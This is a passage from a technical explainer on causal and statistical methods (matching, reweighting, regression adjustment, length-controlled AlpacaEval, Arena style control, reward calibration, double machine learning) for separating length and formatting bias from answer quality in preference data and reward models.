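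The bin width, chosen before matching, limits how much imbalance can remain afterward. Iacus and colleagues measure imbalance as half the sum, over all strata, of the absolute difference between the treated and control shares. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In the 1,000 pairs, 80% of accurate responses and 20% of inaccurate responses are the longer of their pair, so the imbalance is 0.6. Narrower bins would allow less imbalance but leave more responses unmatched.

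Dropping treated units also changes the estimand. Iacus and colleagues list three options when good matches don't exist: abandon the estimate, extrapolate from a model, or report an effect only for the units that have matches. With preference data, the last option could remove most questions that need a long answer. The result would describe questions that people can answer well at either length.

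Propensity-score matching is meant to avoid the shortage by reducing all the features to one number. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the measured features, usually estimated by logistic regression. Here it might be the probability that a response is accurate, given its length and formatting. With one two-valued feature, matching on the score is the same as exact matching. With many features, a long plain response and a short one full of bullet points may both score 60% and count as a match. Such differences even out across a large sample if the model for the score is right. The analyst can check the model only by seeing whether the features balance after matching. Iacus and colleagues warn that a single round of matching can make the balance worse.

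### Why several features exhaust the overlap

Each added feature multiplies the number of strata. Suppose the accurate response is longer in 80% of pairs, has more list items in 80% and has more bold text in 80%, and the three features are independent. The largest of the eight strata then contains 512 of the 1,000 pairs, while the smallest, in which the accurate response is shorter and has fewer list items and less bold text, contains eight.

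When the strata are weighted equally, each of those eight pairs counts as 15.6 pairs, while a pair in the largest stratum counts as 0.24. One wrong label in the smallest stratum therefore affects the estimate as much as 64 in the largest. The effective sample falls from 640 with one feature to 262 with three. With five features, it would be 107 if every stratum contained some pairs, but the smallest of the 32 strata would usually be empty, and weighting can't replace missing pairs.

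Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so combinations such as long and plain are even rarer than they would be if the features were independent. Some features are also rare on their own. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 3% of responses in UltraFeedback contain bold text. Even a strict match on length alone can discard most of the pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) analysed 74,508 pairs, and only 17,029 had two responses within 30 words of each other.

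Finer strata don't necessarily improve the result either. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses an annotator's decision time as a sign of preference strength. Because long texts take longer to read, the method sorts comparisons into eight length buckets and compares times only within the same annotator and bucket. Tests with 2 to 32 buckets showed that grouping by annotator alone, or not grouping at all, would have worked about as well. Grouping by length also weakened the correlation between decision time and preference strength to −0.05. Preferences between longer texts tended to be slightly weaker, so part of the useful signal in decision time had come from length, and the adjustment removed it.

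### Matching on the text itself

An analyst can match texts on their content instead of listing features in advance. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, developed a method for this to study censorship in China. They wanted to pair a censored social media post with a nearly identical one that the censors had missed, and compare what happened to the two users.

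Their method first fits a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of likely words. The model also estimates how word use differs between treated and untreated documents. The analyst then uses coarsened exact matching to match documents on two outputs of the model: their topic proportions and a score for how strongly their words predict treatment. Matching on topics keeps the matched documents similar in subject. Roberts and colleagues point out that without it, a post about protests could match one about pornography because censors were equally likely to remove either. The score captures differences in wording within a topic, such as whether a post describes a march as a protest or as a holiday parade.

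Roberts and colleagues tested the method on 3,201 real journal articles with a simulated treatment and outcome. The true effect was −0.2, and the confounder, which they left out of the method's inputs, was whether an article used quantitative methods. A simple comparison was off by 0.11 on average, matching on topics alone by 0.034, and the full method by 0.022. The full method also discarded more data, keeping an average of 1,447 articles compared with 2,143 for topic matching. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 83% of the time.

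The topic model ignores word order and punctuation, so it would miss most formatting. Two documents of very different lengths can also have the same topic proportions, so an analyst who relied on the model to balance preference data could leave the length difference unchanged unless they added length as a separate variable.

Text matching can be combined with propensity scores. In a medical application, *Matching with Text Data* (2018) first limited the difference between two patients' propensity scores, then chose the match with the most similar text. The effective sample was slightly larger than with propensity scores alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

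A more recent option is to match on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This can remove differences in quality as well as style. Suppose an analyst wants the effect of accuracy and matches correct answers with wrong ones on their embeddings, hoping to hold style fixed. The closest wrong answers will contain nearly the same reasoning with a small slip. Wrong answers that leave out a whole step will have no match, so much of the quality difference that annotators noticed will disappear from the comparison.

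The opposite error can occur when the analyst wants to estimate the effect of length and uses embeddings to hold quality fixed. Two answers about tax may have almost the same embedding even though one gives the wrong threshold. If longer answers give the right threshold more often, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of accuracy.

Roberts and colleagues advise against conditioning on text that results from the treatment, because this introduces bias. An annotator's prompt precedes both responses, so matching on prompts is safer. A response's text reflects its accuracy, length and tone, and an embedding gives no simple way to match on one without another.

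### Length balancing in practice

The best-known test of length balancing is in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023). It used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by current standards, and the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets. Stack's labels come from upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a model wrote the preferred response after being told to be helpful and the other after being told to be unhelpful. The longer response was preferred in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD.

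In one study, researchers grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in bins of 10 tokens (words or parts of words). If, for example, pairs whose preferred response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered those where it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the surplus, so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often. They trained reward models on the balanced pairs and used them to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the outputs.

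| Dataset | Reward model accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation of reward with length, before and after | Mean output in tokens, before and after | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 | – | – |
| Stack | 70.0%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 | 257, 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80.0%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 94, 82 | 44% |

Balancing produced shorter and better answers on Stack, but on WebGPT the balanced reward model was less accurate than always choosing the longer response, which would have scored 55.7%. If better answers tended to be longer, balancing against the label would produce the slightly negative correlations seen on both datasets.

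On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs. The confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. They suspect that a few easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, have a disproportionate influence on training, which equal counts in each bin would not prevent.

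They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length. The reward was highest at a target length $L$ and fell as a response moved away from it:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while standard PPO with a learned reward beat it in 58%. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did one point better than the learned one. The judges' preferences didn't simply follow length. The length-only model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 230 for standard PPO. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and taking the longest gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the length-only reward's win rate fell to 53%. They suggest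 that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to add description instead.

Singhal and colleagues also used stratification to diagnose what PPO had changed. They grouped outputs into 20-token buckets and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from higher scores at a given length. Such gains made up 27% of the increase on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Standard PPO had lengthened the outputs so much that few WebGPT or Stack buckets contained answers from both before and after training, so they repeated the analysis with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. Gains at a given length still made up only 15% of the increase on WebGPT.

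### Discarding formatted responses

Formatting is harder to balance than length, because a few pairs can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback data, removed every pair containing bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, and in which the formatted one always won. They measured the bias on 200 test pairs per feature, which also differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted response half the time.

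| Share of biased pairs added | Bold response wins | List response wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added pairs have so much influence because only the formatting can explain their labels. A dataset could look nearly balanced overall and still contain enough such pairs to teach a strong formatting preference.

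Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% in the first row as a sign that deleting formatted pairs doesn't fully remove the bias. With 200 test pairs, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the evidence is fairly weak. They have stronger evidence that deletion lowers accuracy. Removing every pair with bold text or lists deleted 57% of the training data. The resulting reward model showed almost no preference for either format, but its accuracy on the RewardBench test fell in every category, from 98.3% to 92.2% on chat and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. The smaller dataset probably accounts for much of the loss, because another method that removed the same biases without deleting data kept accuracy close to or above the original.

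### Recent work on rebalancing

Developers still use length filters and balancing, often along with other corrections. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) trains reward models on a length-balanced sample and adds a length penalty to their loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes length control during DPO. Length control made responses much shorter and lowered benchmark scores at that stage. But after reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model scored higher than the alternative, and its training had run more reliably.

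Wang and colleagues go further and give each training pair its own weight. They made many slightly altered copies of a reward model trained on the Skywork preference dataset. If the copies that fit a pair better tended to do worse on a test, they inferred that training on that pair harmed performance on the test. They used these estimates to compute weights meant to move the test results in a chosen direction. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the labels for those pairs.

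The tests came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, while the incorrect answer is in the Hard ones. Wang and colleagues chose weights to improve the Hard results, accepting worse Easy results, and compared these weights with a simpler scheme that weighted pairs by length difference alone.

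| Training data | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Individual weights | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Weights from length difference only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

These figures come from single training runs. Over five runs, the individual weights raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. The weights therefore made the reward model favour length and formatting less, but did not make it better at recognising correct answers. Weighting by length alone reversed the bias: the model did better when the correct answer was shorter or plainer, and its score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues had not tuned the strength of the length weighting, and a milder version might have done better. They used RM-Bench to set the individual weights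 and to evaluate them, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings.

The individual weights caused one serious failure, on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. When the correct response was a full answer and the wrong one was a shorter or plainer refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Restoring their weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons. In these pairs, the chosen response was longer because it answered the question, so weighting against length also discounted part of what made it better.

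One form of stratification by prompt sets separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. This reduced the loss on such questions to 1.7 points, but the overall gain on Hard comparisons fell to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3.

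## Estimating the effect of length and style and subtracting it

Regression adjustment estimates how much each surface feature adds to a response's chance of winning, then predicts the result with that contribution removed. Unlike matching, it keeps every pair, and adding a feature requires one more coefficient instead of doubling the number of strata. But the analyst has to assume a formula for how the features combine.

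### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model

The analyst adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each measured difference between the two responses:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a\,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + c\,\Delta_{\text{lists}} + \dots\big)$$

She fits the coefficients to the labels, sets the differences in length and style to zero, and calculates the resulting win rate. For the 1,000 pairs, this gave coefficients of 0.79 for accuracy and 0.59 for length, and a 69% win rate for the accurate response at equal length.

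Stratification gave 67.5% from the same data. The results differ because stratification averages the two win rates (80% and 55%), while the regression averages their log odds and converts the result back into a probability. Starting from 69%, adding the length effect of 0.59 to the log odds raises the win rate by 11 points, but subtracting it lowers the win rate by 14, because the logistic curve flattens towards 100%. The average of the two win rates is therefore below the rate at equal length. The two methods also have different estimands. Stratification estimates the win rate when the responses differ in length and the accurate one is longer half the time, while the regression estimates it for responses of equal length.

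The 69% depends on the assumed logistic curve, which can't be checked against the table because two coefficients will always reproduce two win rates exactly. The probit curve, a common alternative, would give 68.6%. The choice of curve matters more when the prediction is far from the data. Real datasets contain many length gaps, so an analyst can at least check the prediction against pairs of nearly equal length.

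### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo judges them, and the model's score is its average chance of winning. Models could raise this score by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the score would be if both models' answers were the same length. They fit

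$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under evaluation, $b$ is the baseline, and the $\theta$ terms are their overall strengths. The middle term is the length difference in standard deviations, and the tanh function makes each further increase count for less. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other: $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms are how strongly each model responds to it. Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once from all the models together. They fit everything else separately for each model, so that a new entry doesn't change older scores. The length-controlled score drops the middle term:

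$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In the causal diagram, the choice of model affects the judge directly through the quality of the answers and indirectly through their length. Length is therefore a mediator, and the score is the controlled direct effect of the model with the length difference held at zero. The instruction term serves only to make the estimate more precise.

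The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap could reflect leftover bias, or the concise answers could actually be worse.

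On the adjusted leaderboard, an older GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while several open models with long answers dropped eight places. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is encouraging but not decisive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also like long answers, so the closer match suggests only that GPT-4's judgments favoured length more than theirs did.

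Dubois and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the correction. They cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw score was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted 25.9% at equal length. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the figure to 12.2%. Stratifying by which answer was longer was even more vulnerable, raising the score by 40.8 points.

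The truncated answers lost because they were missing content, which the regression had no variable for. The same thing can happen without any manipulation. If a model sometimes refuses a reasonable request in one line and loses, the regression will attribute part of that loss to the answer's short length.

The correction also extrapolates. Falcon-7B's answers averaged about 478 characters, against the baseline's 2,049. Its corrected score of 4.0%, up from 2.1%, is a prediction about answers four times as long as its usual ones.

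### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site ranks models by their Bradley–Terry coefficients. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to the fit: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

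where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma$ holds the style coefficients. Dividing by the sum means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one. The style-controlled ranking uses $\beta$ alone.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
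| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. In the table, the coefficient on lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the fit includes length, so most of the apparent effect of lists was due to the length of the answers that contained them. The fit doesn't include the correctness or completeness of each answer, and the length coefficient could shrink in the same way if it did.

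| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

If a strong model always writes long answers, the model strengths $\beta$ can account for its quality, and the length coefficient depends mostly on how votes change when the same models write more or less than usual. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. In LMSYS's example of a reasoning question, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient is then too large, and the correction subtracts too much from every model that writes long answers. LMSYS called the analysis observational for this reason and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

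Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, still adjusts for style by regression, and *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its leaderboards, includes the method. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to the emotional tone of answers, with the similar caveat that a positive tone may go with better answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without the style adjustment, in August 2025 after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

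In May 2026 Arena added two more features to the fit, for votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. One corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The position correction is easier to defend than any correction for length. If chance decides which model appears on the left, position is unrelated to quality, and subtracting its effect removes only bias. The case for the company correction is less clear, because a model might continue a conversation better when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns.

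The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) has the same difficulty with loading time. It uses the same kind of regression, with controls for length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but also that the regression may have left out a confounder. The second explanation is plausible, since the slower "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Some of that drop may be a penalty for the extra thinking that improved its answers.

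### Correcting the scores of a trained reward model

Leaderboards have model names to stand in for average quality. A reward model's scores come without them, so a correction has to separate quality from length in some other way. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the score is a sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{len}(y))$$

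To estimate the bias, they plot scores against lengths for a large batch of responses and draw a smooth curve through the points. They use LOWESS, a form of local regression. At each length, it fits a straight line to the nearby points, gives the closest ones the most weight, then refits with less weight on outliers. The corrected difference between two responses is the original difference minus the difference between the curve's heights at their two lengths:

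$$\hat{\Delta}^* = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(\hat{r}(\text{len}(y_1)) - \hat{r}(\text{len}(y_2))\big)$$

This method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models. The average correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The usual alternative, subtracting a fixed amount per character, reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so no single penalty suits them all. Combining the curve with a fixed penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. The same approach produced a gain of about 1.9 points when applied to formatting.

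They then used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores were about 9.5 points higher than with uncorrected scores for a Llama model and about 7 points higher for a Gemma model. That test also corrects for length by regression, so it could share the method's errors. On eight standard benchmarks, which provide a more independent check, DPO with uncorrected scores lowered one Gemma model's average from 63.7 to 55.3. The correction reduced such losses, but so did a fixed length penalty.

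The method assumes that the expected difference in true reward between any two lengths is zero, so 500-word answers must be no better on average than 50-word ones. The 1,000 pairs show what happens when this is false. Suppose the longer responses all have one length and the shorter ones all have another, and a perfect reward model gives 1 to every accurate response and 0 to every inaccurate one. Because 80% of the longer responses are accurate and only 20% of the shorter ones are, the curve has a height of 0.8 at the longer length and 0.2 at the shorter. After the subtraction, an accurate long response scores 0.2 and an accurate short one scores 0.8, so the correction has added a length penalty to a reward model that had no length bias.

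Huang and colleagues report that their method barely changes reward models that have little length bias, and count this as an advantage. But they measure bias by the correlation between score and length, which is high for the perfect reward model too. A developer can multiply the curve by a constant to subtract only part of it, but can't tell from the scores which constant is right.

### Fitting the length curve during training

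*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* estimates a length curve as well, but uses it to retrain the reward model. Its method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, length bias included. A small neural network then learns to predict the reward from the length alone. The network doesn't receive the length as a single number. As the preprint of *Bias Fitting* explains, it receives 16 pairs of sine and cosine values,

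$$\sin\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(y)}{10000^{2j/32}}\Big),\; \cos\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(y)}{10000^{2j/32}}\Big), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 15$$

which make it easier to fit a curve that bends. If $\hat{r}$ is the network's prediction and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, the two models have the losses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\,|\rho(r, \hat{r})|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + |\rho(r, \hat{r})|$$

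The network is trained to predict the reward, and the reward model is trained to fit the labels while keeping its reward uncorrelated with the network's prediction. Training alternates between the two every eight steps.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which the chosen response is longer in 58% of test pairs. The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last three columns cover language models trained with DPO on labels from each reward model. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the model before DPO.

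| Reward model | Accuracy | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63.2% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 |

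The most persuasive figure is the ordinary win rate, which rose by 5.6 points even though the answers became nearly a third shorter. Any preference GPT-4 had for longer answers would have reduced this gain. The gain was smaller with Gemma2-9B, for which *Bias Fitting* reports a win rate of 61.6% for FiMi-RM, 61.2% for ODIN and 59.8% for the standard reward model.

The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. A fixed penalty per token would therefore undercorrect short answers or overcorrect long ones. *Bias Fitting* groups Huang and colleagues' local regression with the linear methods, which is a little unfair because a series of short straight fits can also follow a bend.

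Real quality could also contribute to the bend in the curve. If most questions in the data need about 100 tokens to answer properly, quality would rise with length at first and then level off. Like LOWESS, the network uses only the length and the score, so its estimate of bias will include both kinds of increase. A more flexible curve describes the relation between length and reward more accurately, but it can't separate bias from quality.

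### Double machine learning

An analyst who does have measures of quality could simply add them to the regression. But there may be hundreds of them, with complicated effects, and a mistake in their formula would distort the length coefficient. Double machine learning lets flexible prediction models handle those variables. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* presents it with two equations:

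$$Y = \tau D + g(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad D = m(X) + V$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $D$ is the feature of interest and $X$ is everything else the analyst has measured. The aim is to estimate $\tau$, the effect of $D$, without assuming a shape for $g$ or $m$. The analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from $X$ and another to predict the feature from $X$. She subtracts each prediction from the actual value, leaving the residuals $\tilde{Y}$ and $\hat{V}$, and regresses one on the other:

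$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{V}_i \tilde{Y}_i}{\sum_i \hat{V}_i^2}$$

The predictions for each case come from models trained on other cases, because a model that had memorised the case would leave too small a residual. This step is called cross-fitting.

For the 1,000 pairs, let $Y$ be whether a response wins, $D$ whether it is the longer one and $X$ whether it is accurate. Accurate responses win 75% of the time and are longer 80% of the time. When an accurate response is longer, its length residual is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. It wins 80% of the time in that case, so its average outcome residual is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. When it is shorter, the residuals are −0.8 and −0.20. The ratio of outcome residual to length residual is 0.25 in both cases, and it is the same for inaccurate responses. Being longer therefore adds 25 points to the chance of winning. The raw difference between longer and shorter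 responses is larger, at 46 points (73% against 27%).

The method tolerates imperfect predictions because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each model is off by 5%, the product is 0.25%, well below the sampling error of about 1% expected from 10,000 cases. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5 and a curved confounder, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience* found that ordinary regression was off by about 0.31 at every sample size and that its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Double machine learning was off by less than 0.002.

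However, $X$ contained the only confounder in that simulation, measured exactly. Better prediction models can't correct for a confounder missing from $X$. They also don't solve the overlap problem, because if the measured variables predict length almost perfectly, the length residuals are close to zero and leave almost no variation to analyse.

### When the measure of quality is imperfect

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience* also applies double machine learning to its reward-model simulation, in which length $L$ has no effect on preference. Preference is $2C$ plus noise, where $C$ is content quality, and the noisy measure of quality is $\hat{C} = C + \delta$. Least squares gives length a weight of about 0.53, and double machine learning reduces it to about zero.

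The first weight follows from the set-up. Writing $\sigma^2$ for variances and $\sigma_{CL}$ for the covariance of quality and length, the least-squares weight on length is

$$w_L = \frac{2\,\sigma_{CL}\,\sigma_\delta^2}{(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)\,\sigma_L^2 - \sigma_{CL}^2}$$

The bias in the estimated weight on length is zero if the measure of quality is exact or if quality and length are unrelated. Otherwise, more data won't remove it, because the sample size doesn't appear in its formula. The weight is still correct for prediction, and it does harm only when a language model is trained against it.

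It is less clear that double machine learning found the second weight. The paper describes removing the part of $\hat{C}$ and $Y$ that length predicts, then relating what is left. This estimates a weight for quality but not for length, which drops out of the reward, so length's weight of zero is an assumption of the method. To estimate the effect of length, an analyst would remove the part of $L$ and $Y$ that $\hat{C}$ predicts. In this linear simulation she would get 0.53 again, because $\hat{C}$ is as noisy as before.

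The 1,000 pairs show how quickly errors in measured quality affect the length coefficient. Suppose a fact-checker marks the wrong response as the accurate one in some randomly chosen pairs.

| Pairs marked wrongly | Accuracy coefficient | Length coefficient | Longer response beats an equally good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.89 | 71% |
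| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0.99 | 73% |

The annotators behave identically in every row, with a true length bonus of 0.59. When 20% of the marks are wrong, the regression estimates the bonus at 0.89, because it attributes 0.30 of the credit for accuracy to length. A developer who subtracted 0.89 from the longer response's score would penalize length, and the shorter of two equally good responses would win 57% of the time. With no measure of accuracy, the shorter response would win 60% of the time, the same as after balancing length against the label.

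The main weakness of every method here that estimates a length effect and subtracts it is that it can remove quality too. If longer answers tend to be better and the analyst can't measure how much better, the length coefficient includes some of that quality, and the subtraction removes it. The problem is worst for post-hoc calibration and FiMi-RM, which use no separate measure of quality. Style control is less affected because it includes the strength of each model, but it still misses differences in quality between answers from the same model.

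If experts carefully recheck a sample of a few hundred marks and find that 20% are wrong, the analyst can work backwards from the third row to the first. This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally common in long and short answers. The experts should check that assumption too, since an error is easier to miss in a long answer.

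## Weighting and averaging over who asked, who judged and what was recorded

An annotator's expertise, her instructions and the community she votes in are confounders because they exist before the response does and affect both the responses she sees and the one she picks. Selection can also distort preference data, because users rate, copy or upvote only some of what they read. Methods for both problems weight the data by these background conditions or average over them. These methods change the apparent effect of length only where length is associated with who asked, who judged or what was recorded.

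### Inverse propensity weighting

In the medical chatbot example, technical answers beat the stock reply 80% of the time with experts and 40% with other users. Suppose there are 1,000 users, and that 120 of the 200 experts and 80 of the 800 others receive a technical answer. The propensity score, here the probability of receiving a technical answer, is 0.6 for an expert and 0.1 for anyone else. Inverse propensity weighting divides each result by this probability:

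$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{T_i\,Y_i}{e(z_i)}$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if user $i$ received a technical answer, $Y_i$ is 1 if that answer won, and $e(z_i)$ is the propensity score for a user with background $z_i$. Each of the 120 experts counts as 1.67 people and each of the 80 others as 10, so together they represent all 1,000 users. The experts' 96 wins become 160 and the others' 32 wins become 320. The total is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%, the same as the backdoor formula gave.

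Like propensity-score matching, weighting improves on simple grouping only when the background includes many variables. It also makes the result noisier. In this example, the effective sample falls from 200 to 120, and one non-expert's vote moves the result six times as much as an expert's. Weighting requires overlap, as the backdoor formula does.

### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also predict the outcome directly, with a model $\hat{g}(z)$ of how often technical answers win among users with background $z$. A doubly robust estimator combines this with the propensity model:

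$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat{g}(z_i) + \frac{T_i}{\hat{e}(z_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{g}(z_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the average prediction over all users. The second corrects that average by adding the prediction errors for users who received a technical answer, weighted by inverse propensity. The estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 64% for everyone and the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a 20% chance of a technical answer.

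| Outcome model | Propensity model | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 48% | 0 | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 64% | −16 points | 48% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 64% | 0 | 64% |

When the outcome model is right, its errors average zero among both experts and non-experts, so bad weights don't bias the estimate. When the propensity model is right, the weighted errors show how far off the average prediction is. In the last row, both models are wrong because they leave out expertise, and the estimate is just the raw rate. The same happens when nobody has recorded expertise.

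### Helpful and harmless objectives

In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, known as HH-RLHF, the annotator's objective is a strong confounder because it influenced both the prompt and the judgement. For one part of the data, annotators asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safer response.

In a case study with these data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how closely the type of prompt predicted the annotator's objective, from not at all to perfectly. They tested reward models on consistent cases, where objective and prompt type matched, and on inconsistent ones, such as a provocative prompt whose responses had to be judged for helpfulness. They compared a basic reward model, one with a separate output layer for each objective, and one that added adversarial training. This training discourages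 the shared layers from encoding which objective applied, so that the features they learn are useful for either objective.

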